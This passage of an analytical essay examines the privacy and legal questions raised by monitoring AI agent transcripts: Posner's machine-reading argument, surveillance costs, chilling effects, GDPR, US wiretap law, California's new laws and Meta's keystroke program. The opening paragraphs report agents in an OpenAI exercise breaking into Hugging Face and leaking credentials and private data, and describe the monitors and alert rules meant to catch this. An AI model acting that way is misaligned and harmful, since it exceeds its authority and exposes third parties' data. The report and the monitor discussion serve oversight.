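The new rules for responding may matter more than the extra coverage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On June 27, on-call staff let an exercise continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they should stop it even if they are only unsure.

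An hour could still be too long. On July 11, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face, and the first confirmed leak of that company's internal settings came three minutes later. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have been early enough. That may well be right, since the agents spent days on the message board first. But OpenAI knew what to look for when it assessed this, and its report gives no count of the false alarms the same monitors raise on ordinary research.

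They will also read other people's data. During the attack, agents obtained passwords, private code and rows from private datasets, and some of this material passed through the agents' sessions. Anyone who monitors such a session, or investigates it later, may see files belonging to Hugging Face's customers, who had no dealings with OpenAI's research department.

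## Is privacy lost if only a machine reads?

If one of OpenAI's monitors reads a file that belongs to a Hugging Face customer and finds nothing suspicious, probably no person at OpenAI will ever see that file. Some people would say the customer has lost no privacy. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, made this argument about governments in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). Americans had just learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been conducting electronic surveillance of US citizens outside the usual legal framework. A computer is not a sentient being, Posner wrote, so "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He added that sifting by computer keeps most private data away from human readers.

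Posner accepted that intelligence officers would then inspect whatever the computers picked out. He saw only one valid objection, that officials might use the information to blackmail or intimidate political opponents. He thought this unlikely because the American government leaked so much that such abuse would soon become public. He also wanted the government to use the data only to protect national security.

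The argument fits some cases well. When a monitor reads that the bookkeeper's colleague is on sick leave and finds nothing wrong with the invoice, nobody at the furniture maker learns anything about the colleague. If the transcript is then deleted, it is hard to name anything he has lost.

But the argument depends on what happens after the machine reads. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), a reply from the same day, objected that bureaucratic snoops tend to want everyone under surveillance simply because they can. Posner later defended computer screening of every phone call and email in the country. According to a hostile review in The New York Review of Books, he considered this no great loss of liberty as long as people knew that the computer was only looking for terrorists. That defence relies heavily on a promise that the search will stay limited to terrorists. The point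 about leaks isn't very reassuring either, since an organisation that can't keep its abuses secret may not keep the data secret.

### What a monitor passes on

Posner was writing about computers that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. A language model can summarise a thousand emails and answer questions about them. It matters little here whether the model understands them as a person would. If a manager asks which of his staff have mentioned looking for another job, and the model gives him three names, he learns what he would have learned by reading their messages, in much less time.

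Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, said on a podcast that he can ask Slackbot, Slack's AI assistant, "What are my employees upset about?", according to Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations*. His quoted remarks don't make clear whether Slackbot draws on private messages. In a company as large as Salesforce, the answer needn't identify anyone, but in a team of four, even an answer without names would point to somebody. Entrepreneur also notes that Walmart, Delta Air Lines, Starbucks and other large companies have used an AI firm called Aware to analyse employees' messages.

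A monitor that checks agents has a narrower job, but it still writes explanations. To justify a flag on the late invoice, it might write that the warehouse manager signed for the delivery late because he was at the hospital with his son. The company could have it report only a score and the location of the suspicious passage, but reviewers would then have to open the transcript to understand the flag, and they would see the same detail there, along with the text around it.

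A monitor can also harm people when no person reads anything. Suppose a provider's monitor wrongly flags the payment to the varnish supplier as fraud and automatically suspends the clerk's account. Nobody has seen her mail, but she can't do her job, and she may have to show the messages to a support worker to get the account back. One could call this unfair treatment rather than a loss of privacy, but it still happened because a machine read her correspondence and misclassified it.

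### How much people see

The best argument for machine reading is that the alternative may be worse, because a company that has to check its agents without machines must have people open transcripts. The invented company can have 100 people read random transcripts in full, or it can have a monitor read everything and pass the sessions it flags to people, who spend ten minutes on each. As before, the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

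| Per day | People read a random sample | A monitor reads everything and people check its flags |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time reviewers | 100 | 21 |
| Sessions a person opens | 80 | 1,009 |
| Words that people read | 12 million | about 2.5 million |
| Harmful sessions found | 0.0008 | 9 |
| Sessions opened for each harmful one found | 100,000 | about 112 |

To find nine harmful sessions a day by random reading, the company would need people to open 900,000 transcripts instead of 1,009. So for the same level of safety, machine reading exposes far less to people.

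But companies that relied on samples never came close to that level of safety. They found less and left nearly everyone alone. In the table, full machine reading leads people to open about 13 times as many sessions as before. If an engineer runs 20 sessions a day, people would open five of them a year with the monitor, compared with one every two and a half years under random reading. They would read less of her writing in total, about 12,500 words a year instead of 60,000, but each reader would already suspect that something was wrong.

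Machine reading can also prevent snooping. A reviewer who is free to browse may look up a former partner or a famous customer. A monitor applies the same criteria to every session, and if reviewers can open only the sessions it flags, they can't look people up. But it will flag some people more often than others. A clerk who pays new suppliers every week will repeatedly trigger a fraud monitor, while random sampling would be no more likely to select her sessions than anyone else's.

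All of this assumes that people can't read the transcripts any other way. If a company lets managers search the archive whenever they like, the transcripts aren't private just because its reviewers open few flags.

### When reading was expensive

Before language models, a company that made its staff no promises about privacy might still leave most of their messages unread, because reading them cost too much. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls this protection a latent structural constraint. It is a side effect of the technology of the time, unlike an explicit constraint such as a fence, which somebody built to keep people out. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because nobody can see through it from a distance, so society never needed a law against looking. Surden also notes that the cost of gathering and analysing large amounts of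 information has often protected people's anonymity.

Surden compares these constraints to legal rights. In his sense, a person has a legal right when others have a duty not to do something to them. If difficulty or expense reliably stops others from doing it, the person is about as well protected, but nobody has written the protection down. A new technology can remove it suddenly, before lawmakers notice that people had been relying on it.

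*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts prices on one such protection. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, in which police had followed a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Five Supreme Court justices thought this violated his reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Alito, one of the five, reasoned that such tracking used to take a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. The paper's title refers to his joke that in the eighteenth century it would have taken a very tiny constable hiding in a coach.

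Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated what it would cost US federal agents to track one car.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device attached to the car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location supplied by the network operator | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

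They derived a rule of thumb from these figures. A new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, and the law should then replace the lost protection. Under this rule, the beeper is acceptable because it cut the cost by only about 60%, but GPS tracking is not, because it costs about 1/300 as much as the beeper. Bankston and Soltani admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They also expect the objection that they are punishing the police for being efficient, and they answer that ordinary gains in efficiency are welcome but a radical increase in police power needs a new legal limit.

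Machine reading of transcripts would fail this test easily. The invented company pays $200 for a person to read one transcript, $0.405 for the costly monitor to read it and about $0.04 for the cascade, so the cost falls by a factor of about 500 with the costly monitor and about 5,000 with the cascade. The estimates for cars cover only the cost of collecting locations, not of studying them afterwards. Collecting agent transcripts was already nearly free, because the software writes them anyway, and language models have now made studying them far cheaper.

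The company's total spending rises from $16,000 a day for 100 human readers at $20 an hour to $405,000 a day for full reading by the costly monitor. It pays about 25 times as much to have 12,500 times as many transcripts read. Before, the staff were protected because having people read every transcript would have cost $200 million a day, which no company would pay.

Posner himself took the cost argument seriously in a 2007 ruling on GPS tracking, two years after his article. In a passage quoted by Bankston and Soltani, he wrote that new technology threatens privacy by making surveillance possible that was once "prohibitively expensive". He also refused to assume that tracking every vehicle in the country would raise no constitutional question merely because it did the work of ten million extra police officers more cheaply. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that machine collection can't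 invade privacy, since a program that tracks every car also collects data by machine. He could reply that the threat comes from what people later do with the data, but that is also true of transcripts.

The rule of thumb does not directly bind companies, because it interprets the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits government searches. High costs were also a crude form of protection. Surden points out that structural constraints block harmless and useful behaviour along with the bad. The cost of reading stopped nosy managers, but it also stopped anyone from finding the agent that paid a fraudster. He would have lawmakers decide which of the newly possible activities they want to prevent, and forbid only those. A company could apply the same idea by letting a model search for theft but not for complaints about the boss.

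Other legal scholars have looked for ways to keep some of the friction. Hartzog and Selinger observe that debates about government surveillance are mostly about keeping it "hard but possible", and rarely about banning access to information altogether. In *Search and Seizure Budgets* (2023), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose limiting how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. A company could similarly cap the number of transcripts its people may open each day. That would restore a limit that cost used to impose on human readers, but it wouldn't limit what a manager could learn by asking a model for a summary.

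### What people write when they expect a reader

If Posner were right, and people agreed with him, nobody would behave differently because a computer might be reading. The best test of this came in June 2013, when newspapers revealed how widely the NSA monitored online communications. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether people then avoided sensitive Wikipedia articles. He chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a US government watch list for social media. From January 2012 to August 2014, these articles received more than 81 million views.

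Average monthly views fell by nearly a fifth, from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. Comparing averages could mislead if interest in the articles was already changing, so Penney also fitted separate trends to the months before and after June 2013 and measured the gap between them. By this measure, views dropped immediately by more than 30%.

The evidence for a sudden drop in views is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting one, because the long-term result depends on excluding two months when wars in Gaza sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. When Penney excluded those spikes, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000 a month. With the spikes included, the long-term trend didn't change significantly.

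The study had no true control group, because the surveillance could affect everyone online. Penney compared the results with traffic to other articles to compensate, but another event in June 2013 could still explain part of the drop. The articles also weren't especially frightening. When 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

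The readers who stayed away had no particular reason to think that an intelligence officer would look at their browsing. Even if they worried needlessly, as Posner could say, they lost something by not reading an encyclopedia article that they were entitled to read. What changed in June 2013 was what people knew, so the study measures the effect of learning about surveillance. A company could avoid this effect by keeping its monitoring secret, but it would also lose the deterrent effect, and it might break laws that require notice.

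The Wikipedia study can't separate fear of a machine from fear of the officer behind it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared machine and human surveillance in four experiments and found that people generally reacted worse to the machine.

In the first study, 107 people recalled one time when an AI system monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person did. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI and wanting more to avoid or trick the monitoring. In the second study, 157 students met on Zoom to think up ideas for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched and told them that they weren't producing enough ideas. About 31% of the students monitored by the AI criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with 7% of those monitored by the assistant. When the students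 later worked alone, those in the AI group came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 in the other group.

The assistant had delivered the criticism aloud, while the AI's came in writing, and a human voice may have made it easier to take. In the third experiment, with 117 people, both kinds of monitor stayed in the meeting as a named account without video and sent the same written message. The gap in ideas shrank but remained, at 6.2 against 7.7. Participants also reported less autonomy under the AI and rated its monitoring as more invasive of their privacy. Neither experiment had an AI behind the account, so the students were reacting only to the label.

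In the fourth experiment, which is the closest to a company's choice, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under the algorithm (2.49 on a seven-point scale) than under a person (2.85). When the purpose was to give them feedback for their own development, the difference disappeared, and the algorithm's score rose to 3.18. The purpose therefore mattered about twice as much as whether a machine or a person did the analysis.

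None of these experiments included an unmonitored group, so they don't measure how much harm monitoring itself does. They also tested evaluation of a person's work, while a monitor may check only what the agent did. Staff might accept that more readily, especially if the company promised not to use the results against them. Schlund and Zitek also cite earlier research in which people preferred purely algorithmic tracking when its purpose was their own development, because no person would judge them. People therefore don't always mind a machine less than a human reader, or always mind it more.

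Neither work covers what people write to an AI agent, so the effect of monitoring there has to be inferred. A clerk who expects her employer's monitor to read her messages may not mention that a delivery was late because the warehouse manager was at the hospital, and the agent will then handle the delay without knowing its cause. Or she may give the task to a personal agent on her own account, where the company's monitor can't see it. Either way, the company gets a less complete record than it planned for. The company wants some of this caution, because it discourages employees from asking an agent to falsify an expense claim, but it will also make an employee cautious about asking how to report her boss for fraud.

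The chilling effect could fade as people get used to monitoring, but that wouldn't prove that the monitoring had become harmless. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law makes things worse by ignoring small, everyday intrusions. People get used to each one, and because what the law counts as a violation depends on social norms, the next intrusion seems normal too. Studies of chilling effects would also miss people who don't know about the monitoring, since they can't change their behaviour in response to it. The bookkeeper, for example, will go on mentioning her colleague's illness.

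### Other uses for the record

Posner's argument relied on the government using its data for one purpose. A company that stores transcripts to check its agents can find other uses for them later, and so can anyone who obtains them. Some of these uses already occur with other workplace records.

AI developers want records of real office work to train agents on. According to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*, brokers offer companies six-figure sums for their emails, Slack messages and internal documents, sometimes with 48 hours to decide. The brokers say they remove sensitive information before licensing the rest to AI developers. Employees may get no share of the money, and some may not know about the sale. Whether their consent to workplace data collection covers such a sale is an "ethically gray area", according to law professor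 Ifeoma Ajunwa.

The largest disputed case involves Spirit Airlines, a US airline that stopped flying in May 2026. It left behind about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, and Google proposed to buy internal company data for $10 million. On October 8, more than 120 US lawmakers urged both companies to protect former employees' privacy. Google replied that it wasn't seeking personal information, and that an independent third party would remove such data or strip it of identifying details.

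Removing names may not be enough. In the late invoice example, anyone who knows the varnish supplier could work out who was on sick leave that week. Attempts to anonymise data can also go wrong. IBTimes UK describes a project at Meta to collect employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for AI training. Data that Meta had intended to anonymise became more widely accessible inside the company than planned, and it reportedly included private conversations and performance records. Meta suspended the project. Critics of machine reading fear this kind of leak, in which people gain access to data collected for a machine.

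IBTimes UK describes a trade in emails, messages and documents. It is reasonable to fear that companies will sell their agents' transcripts in the same way, but this is still only a fear. A developer training an office agent would probably pay more for a transcript than for a mailbox, because a transcript links an instruction to each step of the work and to the result. A more complete monitoring archive would be more attractive to such a buyer.

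People can also gain access to the record through the courts. Besides the 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve its logs, Arnold & Porter discusses *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling from February 2026. A defendant had used a consumer AI tool to generate 31 documents. The judge held that they were protected neither by privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with a lawyer confidential, nor by the similar rule for material prepared for a legal case. The defendant had also given up privilege over his lawyers' advice by entering it into the tool.

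The reasoning depended largely on the tool's consumer terms, including a privacy policy that left the user no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. What the provider was allowed to do with the text seems to have mattered, whether or not any of its staff read it. This differs sharply from Posner's view that no privacy is lost until a person looks. The outcome might be different for a business product with stricter terms. No court has yet decided whether someone gives up privilege when a personal agent summarises an email from a lawyer while sorting the inbox. Arnold & Porter considers that risk real but untested.

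The firm also gives an invented example of private and business matters getting mixed. An employee's personal agent orders her lunch most days. Once, it also orders for a client and drafts the expense claim. Her private account now contains a record of company business, and in a later dispute over expenses the other side could ask for it. The employer may be unable to get the agent's instructions and approval logs because they are in her account with the provider.

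A provider that reads every conversation must also decide when to tell the police about a user. With the invented company's figures, its monitor would flag nine people a day who intend to hurt someone and about 1,000 others, such as novelists, frightened relatives and angry but harmless people. If the provider reported every flag, the police would receive all those innocent people's private conversations. It could instead report only threats that name a victim and a time, which would spare nearly all of them but might fail to report someone whose plans were vague.

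Reading everything makes it harder for a provider to avoid deciding whether to report a user. After an attack, a provider that reviews a small sample can truthfully say it never saw the attacker's messages, but one that reads everything has a flag on file and will have to explain why it did nothing. It therefore has a reason to lower its threshold for reporting, which would mean reporting more people, including more who have done nothing wrong.

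## Whose consent does the law require?

The transcript of the late invoice contains the words or names of eight people: the clerk, someone in the IT department, the warehouse manager, the clerk's boss, the supplier's bookkeeper, her colleague on sick leave, and two directors. If a monitor needed everyone's consent, and each person independently agreed 90% of the time, it could read 43% of such transcripts. Fraud would probably be more common in the other 57%, because fraudsters have the most reason to refuse. Lawmakers have therefore mostly avoided making workplace monitoring depend on everyone's consent. In Europe, the employer usually needs a good enough reason to read the transcript. In the United States, notice or the consent of one person in the conversation is often enough.

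### The clerk, the warehouse manager and the bookkeeper

The clerk is the easiest to ask, since her employer can give her a consent form before she first uses the agent. But if she refuses, she may lose a tool she needs for her work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if people give it freely and can withdraw it at any time without suffering for it. European data protection authorities have long advised employers not to rely on consent for monitoring, because employees depend on their jobs for a living. Consent can still work for something optional, such as donating old transcripts to improve the agent, if those who decline lose nothing.

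The warehouse manager never used the agent. The company can tell him about the monitor, but he could avoid it only by not emailing the clerk. The bookkeeper works for another company, and her job requires her to answer customers. Her colleague has no choice, because someone else wrote about him.

| Person | Can they realistically refuse? | Most likely basis in the EU | Position under US federal wiretap law |
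|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Seldom | The employer's legitimate interest | Her consent, which courts often infer from a policy she knew about |
| Warehouse manager | Only by not emailing the clerk | The same | His consent or the clerk's |
| Bookkeeper | Only by not writing to a customer | The same | The clerk's consent is usually enough, but some states require hers too |
| Her colleague | No | Hard to find for details of his health | He took no part in the exchange, so nobody needs his consent |

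### What counts as a good enough reason in Europe

Posner's argument that a machine can't invade privacy doesn't help an employer under the GDPR, which expressly covers automated processing. The employer needs a legal basis even if no person opens the transcript. The bookkeeper isn't a party to the employer's contract with the supplier, so the employer would most likely rely on legitimate interest. Under the three-step test applied by the EU's Court of Justice, the employer must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it.

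The first step is easy, since the GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Health details are harder, because the colleague's sick leave is special category data, for which legitimate interest alone isn't enough. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the stricter rule covers all of it. An agent's transcript looks very much like this kind of mixed data. There are exemptions for duties under employment law and for legal claims, but neither obviously covers the health details of a man who works at another company. Taken literally, the same rule would cast doubt on the legality of any ordinary company mailbox, so judges may well narrow it. No court appears to have applied it to agents' transcripts.

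The employer also has to tell people about the monitoring. The colleague's data came from somebody else, so a public notice can be enough if contacting him would take disproportionate effort. That exception doesn't apply to the bookkeeper, because she wrote to the company herself. A sensible employer would therefore link to a notice about the monitoring in its email signatures. She may then object, and the employer would have to stop processing her data unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

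### Can reading everything be "necessary"?

Under the Court's test, processing is necessary if the employer couldn't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Whether a sample is enough therefore depends on the aim. A sample is enough to estimate how often agents do harm or to find a recurring fault, so reading everything is hard to defend for those purposes. But a sample isn't "just as effective" for stopping every payment to a fraudster.

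But the company would also have to rule out every option between a small random sample and full reading. With the risk score from the earlier example, a perfect monitor at the invented company would find six of the ten harmful sessions by reading only the 10,000 marked as risky. To find the other four, it would have to read 990,000 more transcripts, or about 250,000 for each one. That might be proportionate if the harm is a stolen customer database, but it would hardly be proportionate if the harm is a $300 invoice paid twice. Some of the alternatives also intrude on privacy, because the risk score must use some data from every session, although metadata might be enough.

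Data minimisation, a separate principle of the GDPR, limits personal data to what the purpose requires. It applies to both the number of transcripts and the contents of each. A fraud monitor may need the payment, the approval and the supplier's bank details, but not the warehouse manager's reason for being late. The company could remove such passages before monitoring, but it might remove a prompt injection with them.

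An employer usually has to set out this reasoning in an impact assessment before monitoring starts. The GDPR requires an assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk, and regulators count systematic monitoring and the weak position of employees among the signs of such risk. The assessment has to cover necessity, risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator. A company that had run a sampled monitor for a few months could support its assessment with evidence of which kinds of harm the sample had missed. No European court appears to have decided whether exhaustive monitoring of agents passes the test.

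### The Romanian engineer's messages

The leading European case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for just over a week. It confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him for breaking a ban on private use. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

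The judges gave national courts a list of questions for such cases.

| Question | For a monitor that reads every transcript |
|---|---|
| Did the employer clearly warn the employee beforehand? | Easy to arrange for staff |
| Did it monitor traffic or content, all of it or part, for how long, and who had access? | All content, indefinitely, but few people need access |
| Did it have legitimate reasons? Reading content takes weightier ones. | A known fraud is a better reason than a general worry about agents |
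| Could a less intrusive method have worked? | Perhaps a sample, metadata or checks on payments |
| What were the consequences for the employee? | Few, if the company uses flags only to correct agents |
| Did safeguards protect the employee, above all from reading without warning? | Short retention and limits on access help |

No single factor decides a case. Who has access to the messages matters, which favors machine reading over a sample that people read in full. But the extent of the monitoring counts against machine reading, because Bărbulescu's employer read one man's messages for a week, while the monitor reads everyone's all year.

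A serious risk doesn't always excuse an employer from warning workers that they are being monitored. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills without warning to the cashiers, but the manager had found large stock losses and the filming lasted ten days. Exhaustive monitoring usually starts without suspicion of anyone and has no end date.

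The *Bărbulescu* questions concern the employee's privacy. Bărbulescu's brother and fiancée, whose messages the employer had also read, took no part in the case. The bookkeeper is in the same position, although she still has rights under the GDPR.

### Works councils and the AI Act

In Germany, if staff have elected a works council, their employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. Individual employees couldn't refuse this on their own. The Federal Labour Court has long applied the rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If each transcript is tied to an employee's name, the rule therefore applies even when the company only wants to check its agents. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

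A works council could insist on pseudonyms, deletion after 30 days, or a ban on using flags for discipline. When it has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But its agreement doesn't make unnecessary monitoring lawful. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that workplace agreements must meet the GDPR's standards. The council also can't agree to anything on behalf of the supplier's bookkeeper.

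The EU's AI Act will also require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it to December 2, 2027. Until then, employers still have to give notice under the GDPR and involve works councils.

The duty may not cover monitors of agents. The Act counts AI as high-risk if its intended use is to monitor and evaluate the performance or behaviour of workers. A monitor that looks for prompt injections may fall outside that definition, while one that ranks clerks by how carelessly they supervise their agents clearly falls inside. An employer that buys the first kind and uses it to rank clerks can take on the heavier duties of a system's provider. No court has decided which monitors of agents the definition covers. In either case, the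 employer only has to inform workers, who gain no right to refuse.

### One party's consent, or everyone's

The US federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting calls and electronic messages, but one party's consent is normally enough. If the clerk has agreed to the monitor, the employer doesn't need the bookkeeper's consent. Most federal appeals courts that have considered email hold that interception happens only while a message is travelling, and the bookkeeper's email was already in the mailbox when the agent opened it. A different law protects stored messages against unauthorised access, but it exempts the mail provider, and it lets users authorise access to their own mail. Reading finished transcripts is therefore legally safer than scanning incoming mail or listening to calls.

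The Act also makes exceptions for certain telephone equipment that a company uses in the ordinary course of its business, and for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of theirs. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, describe how a federal court in Illinois applied the provider exception to AI in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*. A patient had sued over software from RingCentral, a phone platform, that transcribed calls to dental clinics and analysed the callers' mood. In January 2026 the judge accepted that secret listening could be an injury that justifies a lawsuit, but dismissed the claim. The reason was that RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", so listening was part of its service.

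A furniture maker doesn't sell communications, and a firm whose only product is a monitor for AI agents may not either. Both would be safer relying on consent. The patient also had made no claim under state law, and the judge left her free to file again.

State law in California and about ten other states generally requires the consent of every party. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a federal judge in California let a claim go ahead in November 2025 against Invoca, whose AI analysed customers' calls to another business. Invoca argued that it was only an extension of the business that took the call. The judge treated it as a possible eavesdropper because the customers alleged that it could use their data for its own purposes and did so. The judge ruled only that these allegations were sufficient for the claim to proceed, and nobody has yet proved them. Courts in California disagree on whether the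 ability to use the data is enough without actual use.

If other courts follow *Valencia*, it will matter whether the furniture maker runs the monitor itself or buys it from a vendor. A vendor would look like an eavesdropper if it were free to train its own models on the transcripts, but would have a better defence if its contract and systems prevented this. Both suits concerned phone calls, though, and judges in California have often found that people who send written messages can't expect them to go unrecorded. The state's law also forbids reading messages in transit without everyone's consent, but reading a transcript written afterwards may not count as that.

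Even a record of consent may be unreliable. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California lawsuits over AI tools that recorded doctor's visits. The patients claim that the AI's notes falsely stated they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. The courts haven't decided whether this is true. A company that uses an agent to record people should have some evidence of their consent that the agent didn't write.

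### New York's notice and California's new laws

Since May 2022, New York employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use have had to tell new staff in writing, get an acknowledgement and post a notice. Acknowledging the monitoring is different from agreeing to it. The law exempts processes that manage the type or volume of messages, don't target particular people and serve only to maintain or protect computer systems. A company might argue that this exemption covers a search for prompt injections, but that would be harder to argue if the search also looked for misconduct by staff. No court appears to have tested the argument. National Law Review's *California's New Workplace Surveillance Law* lists Connecticut, Delaware, Maine and New Jersey among the other states with electronic monitoring laws.

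California's governor signed several laws on AI at work on September 30, 2026, and two of them affect monitors. The first, AB 1883, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to infer an individual's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system, but other monitoring remains legal.

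A monitor of agents could break this rule by accident. The definition of a surveillance tool includes any system that collects employees' communications by means other than direct observation by a person. If the monitor explains a flag by writing that the clerk's boss "seems furious with the supplier", it has arguably inferred his emotional state. The text does not limit the ban to biometric data, although CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it that way. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the comparable ban in the EU's AI Act generally concerns emotions inferred from biometric data, so California may be stricter on this point.

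The penalty is up to $500 per violation. If the invented company's staff were all in California, and its monitor commented on somebody's mood in 0.1% of its million daily sessions, penalties could reach $500,000 a day, more than the $405,000 it pays for full reading. This assumes that each comment is one violation, but the law doesn't define how to count violations. A company could avoid most of the problem by instructing the monitor to report only actions.

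The text also allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but doesn't specify what kind of safety or whether this permits inferring emotions. Lawyers disagree about enforcement too. National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* says employees can sue under AB 1883, while the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments removed that right. The final text supports the *Bill Tracker*, since it gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. However, it mentions employees recovering penalties, and National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* notes that they may be able to claim on the state's behalf under a separate law.

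The second law, SB 947, takes effect on July 1, 2027, and governs how employers use a monitor's flags. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations help make decisions that materially affect people. The law would most likely cover a monitor bought to check agents once an employer used its flags in decisions to discipline staff.

An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on such an output. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output and the employee must get written notice. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. That description has to anonymise other people, which gives the bookkeeper and her colleague some protection even though neither works for the employer.

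The reviewer may corroborate a flag with the same transcript that the monitor read. This is sensible if the transcript shows what happened, but it won't help if an entry is false or the clerk's approval is missing. A person will also have to open some transcripts that only a machine would otherwise have read. SB 947 therefore makes decisions fairer but reduces privacy somewhat.

Neither law requires consent or advance notice of monitoring. A version of SB 947 that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have required advance notice in most cases, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

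### Meta's employees without an opt-out

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff about the Model Capability Initiative, mentioned earlier, which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. It also took occasional screenshots, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The project raised the same questions of consent as monitoring built to catch harmful agents, because it recorded what employees read and wrote.

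When Meta employees asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He added that the tool covered Gmail, so anyone with concerns might prefer not to check personal email at work. Meta was also about to cut a tenth of its workforce, and Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, doubts that employees in that position could really have consented.

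Meta probably didn't need their consent under federal law. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in California held that recording keystrokes on their way from the keyboard to the computer wasn't interception under the Wiretap Act. It's less clear whether capturing emails and chats on screen breaks California's stricter law, because the people at the other end hadn't agreed either.

Some of those people were in Europe. Meta didn't install the tool on computers there, and Carolan writes that EU privacy law doesn't permit this kind of surveillance. That reading is plausible, but no court has ruled on the programme. Meta still told staff abroad, in an internal document quoted in The Daily Herald's *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, that the tool would capture their emails and chats with a US colleague who had it enabled. According to The Next Web's *Meta's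 employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026), it would also capture emails between US account managers and European customers.

Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling found that Meta had told the Irish data protection regulator that EU employees' data didn't fall "within the primary purpose of the tool". This doesn't contradict the document, since a tool can collect a great deal outside its primary purpose. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that people had written their chats to do their jobs, and that training an AI on those chats was incompatible with that purpose. Meta's best reply is that the capture was incidental, but that is harder to believe when the capture covers every message between two offices. The regulator had opened no formal investigation by June 1.

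Meta also said it would separate the data from employees' identities, so it couldn't look up or delete one person's records. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but a conversation usually identifies people through its content, even without a user ID. If the records still identified people, Meta would have had trouble meeting deletion requests from the Europeans in them.

Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that after more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and apply for an exemption. Meta suspended the programme in June because an engineer had discovered the internal leak described earlier. It was still suspended in September, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026), and Meta indicated that participation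 would be optional if it returned. Under German law, a works council could have demanded optional participation before recording began.

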